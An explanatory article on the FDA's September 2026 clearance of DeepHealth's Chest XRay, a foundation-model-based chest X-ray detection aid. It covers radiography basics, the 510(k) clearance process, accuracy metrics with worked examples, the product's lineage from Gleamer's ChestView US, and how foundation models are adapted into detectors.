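# The FDA's September 2026 clearance of DeepHealth's Chest XRay, detection software built on a foundation model

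## Chest X-rays, detection software and FDA clearance

DeepHealth, a subsidiary of the US imaging company RadNet, makes Chest XRay, software that marks possible abnormalities on chest X-rays for a clinician to judge. In September 2026, DeepHealth announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared the software. DeepHealth calls it one of the first such products built on a foundation model, which developers train on a large, broad body of data and then adapt to many tasks.

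A chest X-ray is cheap, quick and very common. *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* ranks it among the most frequent radiological examinations in the world. The trade outlet ITN (2026) gives a figure of 70 million a year for the United States, but the number comes from a software company's announcement. Official figures for England are more reliable but cover X-rays of all body parts. NHS England's *Diagnostic Imaging Dataset Annual Statistical Release 2024/25* (2025) counts 23.5 million in the year to March 2025, nearly half of all imaging tests.

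### How a chest X-ray is made and read

An X-ray tube sends a beam of photons through the chest to a detector on the other side, and the tissues in between weaken the beam. The review *Lung Imaging in Acute Hypoxemic Respiratory Failure* describes the weakening with the Beer–Lambert law. If the beam starts with intensity I₀, the intensity that reaches a given point on the detector is

I = I₀ · exp(−(μ₁x₁ + μ₂x₂ + μ₃x₃ + …))

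Here each x is the thickness of one tissue along the path, and each μ is how strongly that tissue weakens the beam. Dense material such as bone has a high μ and looks white, soft tissue looks gray, and air-filled lung looks dark. A single front-to-back image gives the patient a dose of about 0.01 to 0.02 millisieverts, roughly one to three days of natural background radiation.

Chest X-rays are hard to read mainly because the detector records only the sum in the exponent for each path, not how much each tissue contributed or at what depth. A small tumor adds little to a total that already includes skin, muscle, a rib or two and perhaps the heart.

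The patient's position also affects the image. In the standard view, the patient stands with the chest against the detector and the beam enters from behind. Patients too ill to stand get a front-to-back image, often while lying down. The heart is then farther from the detector and casts a larger shadow, as *Chest Radiography Pearls in Select Adult Congenital Heart Disease* explains. Lying flat also makes it harder to recognize fluid or escaped air around the lungs, according to *Reading chest radiographs in the critically ill (Part I)*. A side view helps readers see the spaces behind the heart and the breastbone.

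Before looking for disease, a careful reader checks that the spine is midway between the inner ends of the collarbones, that at least ten ribs are visible at the back (a sign of a deep breath), and that the heart is no wider than half the chest. A patient who has turned slightly can seem to have an enlarged heart, according to *AI-based radiodiagnosis using chest X-rays*. *Validation of deep learning-based computer-aided detection software* reports that experts search in a set pattern, while less practiced readers tend to look around in no particular order.

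Estimates of how often radiologists miss things vary widely, mostly because researchers divide by different totals. In studies with an everyday mix of normal and abnormal images, radiologists disagreed on 1–3% of them, according to *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading*. Among patients with lung cancer, *Validation of deep learning-based computer-aided detection software* puts the miss rate on chest X-rays at 19–22%. *Lung cancer screening by single-shot dual-energy subtraction using flat-panel detector* gives a similar figure, a detection rate of 70–80%, and attributes the missed cancers mainly to ribs and collarbones lying over the lungs. These higher miss rates are consistent with the 1–3% figure because most people who have a chest X-ray do not have lung cancer.

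Looking back at old images after a diagnosis gives larger numbers. *Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm* cites studies in which signs of cancer were already present in up to 90% of patients with tumors in the outer lung, and in 65–70% of those with central tumors. These figures overstate what a reader could fairly have caught, because someone who knows where the tumor grew can find a faint smudge that a reader would have had little reason to pick out from many similar ones.

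Software works from the same flattened image as radiologists and makes some of the same mistakes. In *International Multicenter Validation of an Expanded AI Diagnostic System for 18 Pathologies*, the software's misses included small lung cavities partly hidden by collarbones or upper ribs, and widening of the central chest in patients who had turned or had not breathed in fully. Software can search the whole image without tiring, but it cannot recover what the detector never recorded.

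### Four kinds of finding

The public definitions of what such software marks come from ChestView US, an earlier product by Gleamer, a French company that RadNet bought in 2026. The FDA's clearance documents for ChestView US list four categories (FDA, 2025).

A nodule is a roughly round spot in the lung tissue. Most are harmless, often scars of old infections, but some are early lung cancers. *Could it Be Diagnosed Earlier?* stresses that the stage at diagnosis is one of the strongest influences on how a patient fares. The usual next step is a CT scan, which builds a three-dimensional picture. Missing a nodule can delay a patient's treatment by months, while a false alarm may lead to a scan and weeks of anxiety.

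Consolidation is an area of lung where something other than air fills the tiny air sacs, which makes it look whiter on an X-ray. The usual cause is pneumonia, which can become dangerous within days in an old or frail person. Bleeding, fluid and some tumors look much the same.

The mediastinum is the space between the lungs that holds the heart, major blood vessels, windpipe and esophagus. The hila are the two places where airways and blood vessels enter the lungs. Gleamer built this category from images in which either region was enlarged and its outline deformed. Possible causes include lymph nodes swollen by infection or cancer, a bulging aorta, and a torn aorta, which can kill within hours.

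The last category, abnormality of the pleural space, combines two conditions. The pleural space is the thin gap between the membrane around the lung and the one lining the chest wall. Air in this gap is called a pneumothorax and lets the lung collapse. If pressure builds up, the patient can die within minutes unless a doctor lets the air out. Fluid in the gap is called a pleural effusion. It is commonly caused by heart failure, infection or cancer, and is usually less urgent. A single accuracy figure for the whole category can hide poor performance on one of the conditions.

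The four categories also leave out many of the things a chest X-ray can show. Amit Gupta, a chest radiologist in Cleveland quoted by ITN, counts more than 100 potential findings. An image the software leaves unmarked may still show a broken rib or a badly placed tube.

### Detecting, triaging and drafting

US rules classify software that analyzes X-rays by the job it does. Detection software, or CADe (computer-assisted detection), falls under 21 CFR 892.2070, where it is called a "medical image analyzer". Under that regulation, such a device is meant to "identify, mark, highlight, or in any other manner direct the clinicians' attention" to parts of an image that may be abnormal. It may not replace a qualified radiologist's review, triage patients or recommend a diagnosis.

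Triage software, or CADt, alerts clinicians to urgent examinations so that they read them sooner. Under its own regulation, 892.2080, it may not mark a location on the original image or remove any case from the queue. A hospital that wants both an early warning of a pneumothorax and a box drawn around it therefore needs two regulated functions. ITN reports that Qure.ai, for example, has clearance for triage of pneumothorax and effusion and a separate clearance for its detection product.

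Two further regulations cover software that characterizes a lesion, for instance as suspicious for cancer (CADx), and software that both finds and characterizes lesions (CADe/x). In April 2026 the FDA refused a petition from the company Harrison.ai to exempt certain software of all four types from premarket review. According to Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, the agency reasoned that evaluating a detection task requires different methods from evaluating a diagnostic score.

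Report-drafting software writes the text of the radiologist's report, which the radiologist then corrects and signs. None of the four definitions mentions writing text. A radiologist can easily dismiss a stray box, but checking a drafted statement that the lungs are clear means reading the whole image again.

### What a 510(k) clearance is

US law sorts medical devices into three classes by how much control they need. The FDA's examples include elastic bandages for Class I, powered wheelchairs for Class II and implantable pacemakers for Class III. The general rules for all manufacturers are not enough for Class II devices, but regulators know enough about the device type to write extra requirements, called special controls. Class III devices typically need premarket approval.

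A new type of device is in Class III by default. Manufacturers commonly get a device out of that class by filing a 510(k), named after a section of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The manufacturer notifies the FDA at least 90 days before it plans to sell the device, and argues that the device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. According to FDA's *The 510(k) Program* (2014), both devices must have the same intended use. The new one may use different technology, but only if the differences don't raise new kinds of question about whether it is safe and works. If the technology does differ, the manufacturer must also show that the new device is as safe and effective as the older one.

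The FDA uses "equivalent" more broadly than people do in ordinary speech. The predicate for ChestView US was Aorta-CAD, which marks calcium in the aorta and widening of it. The two products share no finding categories, but the FDA accepted the comparison because both draw boxes on chest X-rays to help physicians notice findings, which the agency treated as one intended use. A clearance therefore does not imply that an older product had already been shown to find nodules.

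The special controls add requirements beyond comparison with a predicate. For a medical image analyzer, the manufacturer must describe the algorithm and its limitations, report how the device performs on its own, and show with test results that clinicians read images better with it. The test cases must include enough patients from important subgroups, and the labeling must describe situations in which the device may fail. Most 510(k)s require less; only a small percentage need clinical data, according to the FDA's consumer guide. In the April 2026 letter that Carey describes, the FDA examined several years of submissions under one product code for this kind of software and found that it had put every one on hold, in each case partly because of problems with performance testing.

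In February 2020, the FDA's *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* moved lung-nodule detectors for X-rays from Class III to Class II. One commenter had asked the agency to require data from clinical use after clearance. The FDA declined, citing nearly 20 years of experience with the devices and no adverse-event reports about them in the previous ten. The lack of reports is weak reassurance, because people can report only the errors they notice. The FDA wrote in its 2026 letter that, for an individual patient, the true state of disease may not be known before the software's output has led to a misdiagnosis.

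Clearance differs from approval, although press coverage often confuses the two. Premarket approval requires an independent demonstration that a device is safe and effective, while a 510(k) clearance rests on a comparison with another device, according to FDA's *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process*. Under a rule reproduced in FindLaw's *Misbranding by reference to premarket notification*, a finding of equivalence "does not in any way denote official approval of the device", and a company that suggests otherwise is misbranding its product.

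### How testers measure accuracy

Detection software scores each possible finding, and testers compare the scores with a reference standard, the answers they treat as correct. Suppose a program scores ten chest X-rays from 0 to 100 for the presence of a nodule. Three radiologists have already studied the images together and decided that four show a nodule. Their decisions are the reference standard in this example.

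| X-ray | Software's score | Panel's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A | 92 | Nodule |
| B | 81 | Nodule |
| C | 66 | No nodule |
| D | 58 | Nodule |
| E | 45 | No nodule |
| F | 34 | Nodule |
| G | 29 | No nodule |
| H | 20 | No nodule |
| I | 12 | No nodule |
| J | 5 | No nodule |

The manufacturer has to choose a threshold score, called the operating point, above which the software draws a box. Sensitivity is the share of X-rays with a nodule that the software flags, and specificity is the share of X-rays without a nodule that it does not flag.

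| Operating point | X-rays flagged | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | A, B | 2 of 4 (50%) | 6 of 6 (100%) |
| 50 | A, B, C, D | 3 of 4 (75%) | 5 of 6 (83%) |
| 30 | A to F | 4 of 4 (100%) | 4 of 6 (67%) |

The software is the same in every row except for its threshold. A buyer therefore learns almost nothing from a sensitivity quoted without its specificity, since a program that flags every image has 100% sensitivity. ChestView US uses two thresholds at once, marking possible findings with a dotted box and more confident ones with a solid box.

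The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity on the vertical axis against the false-alarm rate (1 minus specificity) on the horizontal axis, for every possible threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen abnormal case scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. The four abnormal and six normal images here form 24 such pairs. A and B each outscore all six normal images, D outscores five and F outscores four, so the abnormal image scores higher in 21 of the 24 pairs, an AUC of 0.875. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. Because the AUC covers all thresholds, a product with an excellent AUC can still ship with a badly chosen threshold.

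All of these numbers depend on the panel's judgment. If a CT scan later showed that X-ray C did contain a nodule, behind a rib, which the three radiologists had overlooked, the software's "false alarm" would become a correct detection. There would then be five abnormal and five normal images, with 24 of the 25 pairs in the right order, and the AUC would rise to 0.96 even though the software's scores hadn't changed. If the panel and the software both miss a nodule, the test records a correct negative.

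Test results also depend on whether testers score whole examinations or individual locations. If they score whole examinations, a box on the left lung counts as a success even when the nodule is in the right lung.

Finally, disease is unusually common among the ten invented X-rays. If a clinic used the operating point of 50 and 20 of every 1,000 patients had a nodule, the software would flag 15 of those 20 patients and about 163 of the 980 without a nodule, assuming sensitivity and specificity stayed the same. Only about one in twelve flagged X-rays would show a nodule.

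## What the FDA cleared and what the public record shows

DeepHealth announced the clearance on September 16, 2026. According to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026), Chest XRay marks suspected abnormalities in the same four categories as ChestView US.

DeepHealth says it trained the underlying foundation model on large volumes of chest X-rays, and that the model should make it faster to develop detection of further findings. It also says European customers already use the same model through a version of Chest XRay with a CE mark, which medical devices need for sale in the European Union. The company says that version analyzes more than 2.8 million examinations a year.

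Nearly all of this information comes from DeepHealth alone. The clearance is the most reliable part, because the FDA publishes its 510(k) decisions and a false claim would be easy to catch. The statements about the model are much harder to check. Hall (2026), in *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod*, attributes the "one of the first" claim to DeepHealth and adds no independent description of the model.

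The European figure works out to about 7,700 examinations a day. That is a lot of use, but it isn't evidence of accuracy, because a hospital can send every chest X-ray through such software automatically, whether or not anyone looks at the result. The European and American products could also differ despite sharing a model, for example by using different thresholds.

### The missing FDA record

Normally anyone can check a clearance by looking up its 510(k) number. The number starts with a K and the last two digits of the filing year, so ChestView US, K241620, was filed in 2024. The record gives the decision date and usually links to a summary that names the predicate and describes the tests. No number, decision date, predicate or summary for the September 2026 version has so far been found in indexed FDA records.

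Delay may be part of the explanation. The FDA updates its public list of devices that use AI only periodically. The September 4, 2026 update has 1,614 entries, with the latest decision dated June 29, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). The list is incomplete even for the period it covers. The agency finds devices mainly by looking for AI-related terms in their public summaries, and it leaves devices whose summaries aren't yet public for a later update, as FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* explains.

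A second list, *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026), comes from Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies with FDA submissions. It includes three DeepHealth products authorized between April 1 and June 24: one for prostate MRI, one for mammograms and one that finds calcium in the arteries of the breast. It includes no chest X-ray detector from DeepHealth or Gleamer, so the FDA probably cleared Chest XRay after June 24.

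A search by company name could easily miss a clearance listed under an unexpected name. Innolitics' table lists the prostate software under Quantib B.V., although the product's name begins with "DeepHealth". 510k Database's *K241620 ChestView US* lists two clearances for Gleamer SAS, both from 2025, but Gleamer's fracture-detection software BoneView reached the US market in 2022.

Without the summary, an outsider cannot know how many X-rays the manufacturer tested the new version on, how often it was right, or whether clinicians read X-rays better with it. If the FDA cleared it under the usual regulation for detection software, the manufacturer must have submitted these results, because the regulation's special controls require them. The results for ChestView US cannot replace them, because a new model can make different mistakes from an old one even if the product's name and categories stay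 the same.

The FDA cautions that its published summaries omit most of what a manufacturer submits. A manufacturer may also skip the summary and file a "statement", which is only a promise to supply information on request.

### From ChestView to Chest XRay

Gleamer, founded in Paris in 2017, became known for BoneView. The FDA received its submission for ChestView US on June 5, 2024 and cleared the product 267 days later, on February 27, 2025. Gleamer stressed in its announcement that the software marks several kinds of finding directly on the image, which triage software for chest X-rays does not do.

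The predicate was Aorta-CAD (K213353), made by Imagen. The summary for ChestView US compares the two products on 13 features and rates 11 of them "Same". For example, both products analyze digital chest X-rays of adults in the cloud and return boxes to the hospital's image viewer. They differ in the findings they mark and in their intended users. Aorta-CAD is for physicians in general, while ChestView US is for two specialties. The summary lists the machine learning method for both as "Supervised Deep learning", meaning the developers trained the software on examples with known answers. The summary does not mention a foundation model.

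RadNet announced on March 2, 2026 that it had bought Gleamer and would make it part of DeepHealth. According to Axente's *RadNet Acquires Gleamer* (2026), the price was up to €230 million in cash, part of it dependent on a later milestone. Gleamer then had more than 130 staff and over 700 customer contracts in 44 countries, and expected about $30 million in annual recurring revenue for 2026.

RadNet also runs imaging centers, and X-rays make up almost a quarter of its imaging volume. It planned to use Gleamer's software in those centers and expected cost savings by the third quarter of 2026. RadNet therefore sells Chest XRay and could become one of its largest users, so it would have a financial interest in any good results reported from its own centers.

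After the purchase, Gleamer's products began to appear under DeepHealth's name. AuntMinnie's *DeepHealth secures FDA clearance, CE marking for neuro, prostate AI* mentions one of them, LumbarMR. For the chest software, the clearest evidence is a listing in the online marketplace of Sectra, a Swedish company that sells systems for storing and viewing medical images. The listing, *Chest Xray*, describes the product as "cleared as ChestView US in the US and ChestView in Rest-of-the-World" and names Gleamer as the manufacturer and DeepHealth as the distributor.

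The listing is undated, so it may describe the product as it was before the September clearance, or it may not have been updated since. Either way, two US versions have been called "Chest XRay", so a buyer who finds test results under that name needs to ask which version was tested.

The September 2026 version is probably the successor to ChestView US. The two share a name and categories, and both appear to be linked to the European product. DeepHealth says the new version has the same underlying model as its CE-marked Chest XRay, and Sectra lists the product sold outside the United States as Gleamer's ChestView. The title of DeepHealth's press release, to which Hall links, calls the product "next-generation", which suggests there was an earlier one.

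None of this rules out a more complicated history. DeepHealth had its own developers before it bought Gleamer, and they could have built a new detector and given it the old one's name and categories. Engineers could also have replaced nearly everything inside ChestView except the screen that the clinician sees. In that case, "successor" would describe the product fairly but mislead readers about the model.

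The FDA summary could largely settle whether Chest XRay descends from the device cleared as K241620, if it names that device as the predicate and Gleamer as the applicant. A Special 510(k) submission would also be nearly conclusive, because that shorter route is for certain changes to a manufacturer's own cleared device. Among the AI devices in Innolitics' second-quarter table, the median wait for a decision was 29 days on this route and 170.5 days on the traditional one.

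In AccessGUDID, the national database of device identifiers, *ChestView US* lists version 1.0.X of Gleamer's software as in commercial distribution. A new entry there with a higher version number, or with Chest XRay as the brand name, would also support the link.

### What ChestView US shows a clinician

The summary for ChestView US describes in detail how X-rays reach the software and how its results reach the clinician. Hospitals store images and display them to doctors using a PACS (picture archiving and communication system). When a new chest X-ray arrives in the PACS, a gateway sends it to ChestView US in the cloud. The software analyzes the image and sends back a result file, which the clinician can open beside the original.

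The result file contains copies of all the images in the examination, with any boxes drawn on the copies. The software does not alter, delete or reorder the originals. It therefore helps only once a clinician has opened the examination. Niccolò Stefani of DeepHealth says in the September announcement that Chest XRay supports "the urgency of high-impact acute care", but moving urgent cases up the queue is the function of triage software.

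ChestView US can return three kinds of result:

| Result | Text above or with the images | What else the clinician sees |
|---|---|---|
| At least one suspected finding | "CHESTVIEW ROI" and a list of the findings | Labeled boxes, the total number of boxes, and the four categories the software covers |
| No suspected finding | "NO CHESTVIEW ROI" | The four categories the software covers |
| Software could not process the examination | "OUT OF SCOPE" | A caution message with the reason |

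"ROI" stands for region of interest. Suppose the software analyzes a woman's chest X-ray and gives a spot in her right lung a score of 40 for nodule and an area at the base of her left lung a score of 90 for pleural space abnormality. If the lower threshold is 30 and the upper one 60 for both categories (all four numbers are invented), the header lists both findings. The spot gets a dotted box because its score lies between the thresholds, and the area at the base gets a solid box because its score is above the upper one. The footer gives a total of two.

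The style of the line reflects the software's confidence, not how dangerous the finding is. An old, harmless scar that looks very much like a nodule can get a solid box, while a faint sliver of air around the lung, which may be an emergency, gets a dotted one. The software labels both air and fluid "Pleural space abnormality", so the clinician can't tell from the label which one it has found. For the woman with the cough, a mark at the base of the lung is more likely to be fluid, but she needs someone to look at the image and decide.

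"NO CHESTVIEW ROI" means only that no region reached the lower threshold in any of the four categories. The message is easy to misread as "normal", so Gleamer prints the list of categories beside it. "OUT OF SCOPE" means that the software has produced no result, because the examination falls outside the approved uses or lacks information that the software needs. A child's X-ray should trigger this message.

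### Users and patients

The FDA cleared ChestView US for radiologists and emergency medicine physicians. Emergency physicians have less practice than radiologists at reading chest X-rays, but they often have to act on one before a radiologist has read it, for instance at night. The stated use does not cover family doctors or nurses. It also does not cover patients checking X-rays at home, since the software is available only by prescription.

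The patients must be adults with symptoms such as breathlessness, cough or pain, or with a suspected finding of the relevant kind. The stated use therefore doesn't cover screening healthy people, for example with routine X-rays of job applicants. Disease is rare in such groups, so most boxes could be false alarms, as in the invented clinic of the previous section.

ChestView US is a concurrent reading aid, so the clinician may look at the boxes while reading the X-ray. Some other detection software works as a second reader, showing its marks only after the clinician has read the image alone. Concurrent reading is faster, but a clinician who sees the boxes first may search the rest of the image less carefully. Under the clearance, the clinician still makes the diagnosis, and the software does not replace other tests.

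For the September 2026 version, the public sources confirm only some of these conditions:

| Condition | ChestView US | September 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Detection | Detection |
| Findings | Four categories | The same four |
| Users | Radiologists and emergency physicians | Radiologists; emergency physicians unconfirmed |
| Patients | Adults with symptoms or suspected findings | Unconfirmed |
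| Images | Front and side views | Chest X-rays; views unconfirmed |
| Role | Concurrent aid | Support for interpretation; timing unconfirmed |
| Display | Dotted and solid boxes | Marks locations; style unconfirmed |

Sectra's listing for "Chest Xray" specifies symptomatic adults and concurrent reading, but it ties the product to the older clearance, so it can't establish the conditions of the new one. Most of the old conditions probably still apply. The regulation for detection software doesn't allow it to replace a radiologist's review. Extending the product to children would have required tests on children, and the company would have had good reason to advertise such an extension. Still, a hospital should take the conditions from the new version's labeling, not the old summary.

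### "One of the first"

Hall describes DeepHealth's Chest XRay as one of the first AI platforms built from a foundation model to win clearance for help in assessing chest X-rays. The claim is limited to that use. Aidoc had already announced a clearance for software built on a foundation model in January 2025, for triage software that flags rib fractures. According to the announcement, carried by The ICE Community, the software is a new version of an existing product, rebuilt on Aidoc's foundation model CARE1.

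The FDA had cleared that version of Aidoc's product on December 11, 2024, about 21 months before DeepHealth's announcement. It analyzes CT scans and alerts clinicians to urgent cases, while Chest XRay marks places on an X-ray. DeepHealth was therefore not first with a foundation model in medical imaging, but Aidoc's product does not contradict the narrower claim about chest X-rays.

Qure.ai's qXR-Detect, which the FDA cleared on January 16, 2026, comes closer. This detection software marks findings on chest X-rays in six groups, including bone and hardware, according to AuntMinnie's *Qure.ai secures FDA clearance for chest x-ray CAD software*. The clearance summary states that Qure.ai replaced an older type of image-processing network with a vision transformer, according to Innolitics' *Foundation Models in AI SaMD* (2026). Many foundation models for images are vision transformers, but a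 developer can also train a vision transformer from scratch for a single task. Whether qXR-Detect reached the milestone before Chest XRay therefore depends on how Qure.ai trained it.

| Product | FDA clearance | Images and task | Link to a foundation model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aidoc, rib fractures | December 11, 2024 | CT, triage | Aidoc's announcement; the FDA summary has only "deep learning" |
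| Aidoc, CARE Multi-triage CT Body | January 7, 2026 | CT, triage | The FDA summary uses the term |
| Qure.ai, qXR-Detect | January 16, 2026 | Chest X-ray, detection | The FDA summary mentions a vision transformer |
| Aidoc, CARE Multi-Triage CT for four conditions | February 26, 2026 | CT, triage | The FDA summary uses the term |
| DeepHealth, Chest XRay | Announced September 16, 2026 | Chest X-ray, detection | DeepHealth's announcement |

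Another candidate, Cognita CXR, is ruled out because the FDA had not cleared it. This generative model, which drafts a report from a chest X-ray, received Breakthrough Device designation, according to Hall's *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA’s Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026). The designation gives a developer closer contact with the agency and priority review, but does not permit it to sell the device.

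There may be other rivals that the public record doesn't reveal. As of May 1, 2026, Innolitics had found the words "foundation model" in only two 510(k) summaries, both for Aidoc's CT products, though it counted 14 devices that use such models or related designs. Innolitics thinks manufacturers deliberately describe new technology in familiar terms to make their products look more like the predicate and to tell competitors less.

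That explanation is plausible, since a 510(k) depends on similarity to an existing device, but Innolitics sells advice on this kind of wording and its count is generous. It inferred eight of the 14 from press releases, published research or the breadth of what a product can do. One of the eight is Paige Prostate, which Innolitics describes as older than Paige's foundation model. The absence of the term "foundation model" from the ChestView US summary is weak evidence that the product doesn't use one, since Aidoc's summary for rib fractures also omits the term and Aidoc says its product does.

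The FDA's list of AI devices does not yet label those that contain foundation models. The agency said in July 2025 that it would "explore methods to identify and tag" these devices, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update*. Meanwhile, it encourages manufacturers to state in their public summaries whether a device contains a foundation model. IntuitionLabs' guide, updated in October 2026, still describes the labels as a future step.

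Working out which product came first would also require a definition of "foundation model." DeepHealth says its model learned from chest X-rays, which makes it broader than a program trained only to find nodules but narrower than a model trained on whole-body scans and written reports. A strict definition might exclude it, while a loose one might include several earlier products. The description "one of the first" is believable for chest X-ray detection, but nobody outside the companies can currently determine the order in which the products appeared.

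### Whose foundation model?

DeepHealth has worked with at least one outside supplier of foundation models. AuntMinnieEurope's *DeepHealth partners with HOPPR on foundational AI model* describes an agreement with HOPPR, a company that develops AI for medical imaging. The two companies planned a general model using DeepHealth's data and expertise, and versions adapted to detect breast, prostate and lung cancer.

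In July 2025 HOPPR released a foundation model for chest X-rays, named after Marie Curie. Customers can adapt it with their own images, and DeepHealth was the first commercial partner to do so, according to Imaging Technology News' *HOPPR Releases New Chest Radiography Model* (2025). The evidence leans against this being the model inside Chest XRay.

At its release, HOPPR's service produced binary classifiers, which answer a yes-or-no question about an image, such as whether it shows a pneumothorax. Chest XRay has to mark where the abnormality is, so DeepHealth would have needed more than a binary classifier. DeepHealth also calls the foundation model "proprietary" in the title of its press release, a word companies normally use for technology they own. If the CE-marked Chest XRay is Gleamer's ChestView, the model that European customers use most likely comes from Gleamer, which RadNet did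 not own when DeepHealth adopted HOPPR's model.

The foundation model could still be licensed from HOPPR or combine work from several teams. Innolitics counted DeepHealth's mammography software, Saige-Dx, among products linked to foundation models because of the partnership, although the FDA summary for Saige-Dx has only generic language. The same inference would be no stronger for Chest XRay. Published test results for HOPPR's model should not count as evidence about Chest XRay unless DeepHealth confirms a connection.

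## How a foundation model becomes a chest X-ray detector

A foundation model for chest X-rays converts an image into lists of numbers that describe its contents. It doesn't draw boxes around abnormalities by itself, so developers add another part and train it to find disease using those numbers.

Older detectors skip the general description. A developer collects X-rays labeled for certain findings, such as pneumonia, and trains one network to reproduce the labels. Most systems worked this way in 2022, according to *Deployment and validation of an AI system for detecting abnormal chest radiographs*, and many learned from the same few public collections, each with labels for about 14 findings. CheXNet, an early landmark, was a pneumonia detector that *Using Large Language Models To Translate Machine Results To Human Results* (2025) credits with outperforming radiologists at that task. Such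 a network can become very good at detecting the findings in its labels, but to add another finding, the developer needs another set of labeled X-rays, and for a rare disease there may not be enough of them.

With a foundation model, the developer first trains a large network on as many chest X-rays as possible, often without labels, in a stage called pretraining. The developer then trains the system for a particular task on a smaller set of labeled images, which is called adaptation. Many tasks can share one pretrained network, so adding a task should take less work. When DeepHealth adapted HOPPR's model in 2025, it had a customized classifier in use within weeks, according to Imaging Technology News.

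The two routes overlap more than the marketing suggests, because both involve pretraining a network and then adapting it. *Resolution-dependent self-supervised transfer in chest radiograph classification* (Tayebi Arasteh, Shaigan and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers of older systems commonly started from a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and then trained it further on X-rays. Foundation models differ mainly in that they learn from more material, a smaller share of which needs labels.

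### Patches, the encoder and its vectors

The pretrained network is an encoder, often a vision transformer. Pérez-García, Sharma and colleagues (2024) introduced a typical example, Microsoft's RAD-DINO, in *Exploring scalable medical image encoders beyond text supervision*. RAD-DINO takes an X-ray of 518 by 518 pixels and divides it into a 37-by-37 grid of 1,369 square patches, each 14 pixels wide. It then turns each patch into a vector of 768 numbers.

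The vectors then pass through a series of layers, each of which updates every vector with information from the others. The vector for a gray patch at the base of the left lung can therefore depend on whether the right lung looks the same. The last layer produces one vector for each patch and one for the whole image.

The vectors are useful because similar tissue tends to get similar vectors, though a single number in a vector usually means nothing to a human reader. Pérez-García and colleagues picked a patch showing a lung nodule in one patient's X-ray and looked for the patches with the most similar vectors in another patient's X-ray. In the examples they show, these patches also lay on a nodule.

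Researchers often judge an encoder by freezing it (leaving its settings unchanged) and training only a very simple classifier on its vectors. If this classifier can recognize a disease, the vectors must already contain the relevant information. Developers can instead fine-tune the encoder, adjusting its settings as well as training the classifier.

### Two ways to pretrain

Self-distillation trains an encoder using only images. Moutakanni, Bojanowski and colleagues used it to train RayDINO, a model from Meta and several French institutions, in *Advancing human-centric AI for robust X-ray analysis through holistic self-supervised learning* (2026). The method uses two copies of the encoder, a "student" and a "teacher". The developer cuts large and small crops from one X-ray, distorts them slightly and gives the teacher only the large ones. Training adjusts the student so that its vector for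 one crop matches the teacher's vector for a different crop of the same X-ray. The teacher's settings are a slowly moving average of the student's, so both improve together.

A second exercise covers some patches, and the student has to predict the teacher's vectors for them from the surrounding patches. This trains the patch vectors, which a detector needs to place its boxes. The student could easily match crops without learning anything useful by giving every X-ray the same vector. Developers prevent this with several safeguards, including a term that pushes the vectors of different X-rays apart.

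Cropping works better for photographs than for X-rays. A dog is usually still recognizable when a crop shows only half of it, but a crop of the upper lung may leave out the only nodule in the image. If the teacher's crop includes the nodule and the student's doesn't, training the two to produce matching vectors favors vectors that contain no information about the nodule. The developers of both models changed the standard recipe for X-rays. RayDINO's small crops, for example, are 224 pixels on each side, compared with 96 in the original recipe.

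Contrastive learning uses X-rays together with their radiology reports. A second encoder turns each report into a vector, and training brings the vectors of an X-ray and its own report closer together while separating the X-ray from other patients' reports. The usual loss function, the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible, is

L = −(1/N) · Σᵢ log [ exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) ]

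N is the number of X-rays in the current batch, each with its own report. The index i runs over the X-rays and j over the reports, both from 1 to N. The similarity sᵢⱼ between the vectors of X-ray i and report j ranges from −1 to 1, and sᵢᵢ is the similarity between an X-ray and its own report. The temperature τ is a positive number that controls how much small differences in similarity count. Σ means a sum, exp is the exponential function and log is the natural logarithm. The fraction in brackets is the probability that the model assigns to the correct report.

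Suppose a batch has three pairs and τ is 0.1. The first X-ray has a similarity of 0.8 with its own report and 0.5 and 0.2 with the other two. The fraction is exp(8) / [exp(8) + exp(5) + exp(2)], or about 0.95, and this X-ray adds 0.05 to the sum. If the 0.8 and the 0.5 changed places, the fraction would fall to about 0.05 and the X-ray would add 3.05. The common version of the method also runs the calculation from each report to all the X-rays and averages the two results.

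The formula also shows a weakness of learning from reports. Radiologists often describe a healthy chest with a stock phrase, such as "No cardiopulmonary process". If two patients in a batch have that same report, their report vectors are identical and the fraction can't rise above one half for either patient. Training then does nothing to make the model record differences between the two chests. Pérez-García and colleagues suspect that this discards useful visual detail, so they built RAD-DINO without reports.

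Training on reports does help a model learn which visual differences doctors care about. In tests of frozen encoders, two models trained on reports recognized an enlarged heart better than RAD-DINO did, while RAD-DINO did better on tuberculosis and lung scarring. Reports describe the heart often and clearly, but in the collection used to train both of those models, fewer than 1% of reports mention either tuberculosis or lung scarring.

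### From vectors to boxes

The developer attaches a detection head to the encoder so that the model can mark where a finding is. *Toward Foundation Detection Models via Example-Based Grounding in EM-DETR* (Bhat, Georgescu and colleagues, 2026) describes a head that builds on Grounding DINO, a general-purpose detector. The head receives the encoder's vectors and vectors for the names of the findings, such as "pneumothorax". It proposes regions of the image that may match a name. For each region, it returns the coordinates of a box and a score for each finding.

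Even after pretraining, training the head requires images on which people have drawn boxes. For one set of 16,953 X-rays, two radiologists independently reviewed each image for 16 findings and a third settled their disagreements.

The head has to learn both what something is and where it is, so its training combines several losses. *CWCD* (2026) fine-tuned Grounding DINO to draw boxes around anatomical regions on chest X-rays, using a contrastive loss for the labels and two losses for the position. The first position loss adds up the errors in the box's coordinates, and the second depends on how well the predicted box overlaps the correct one.

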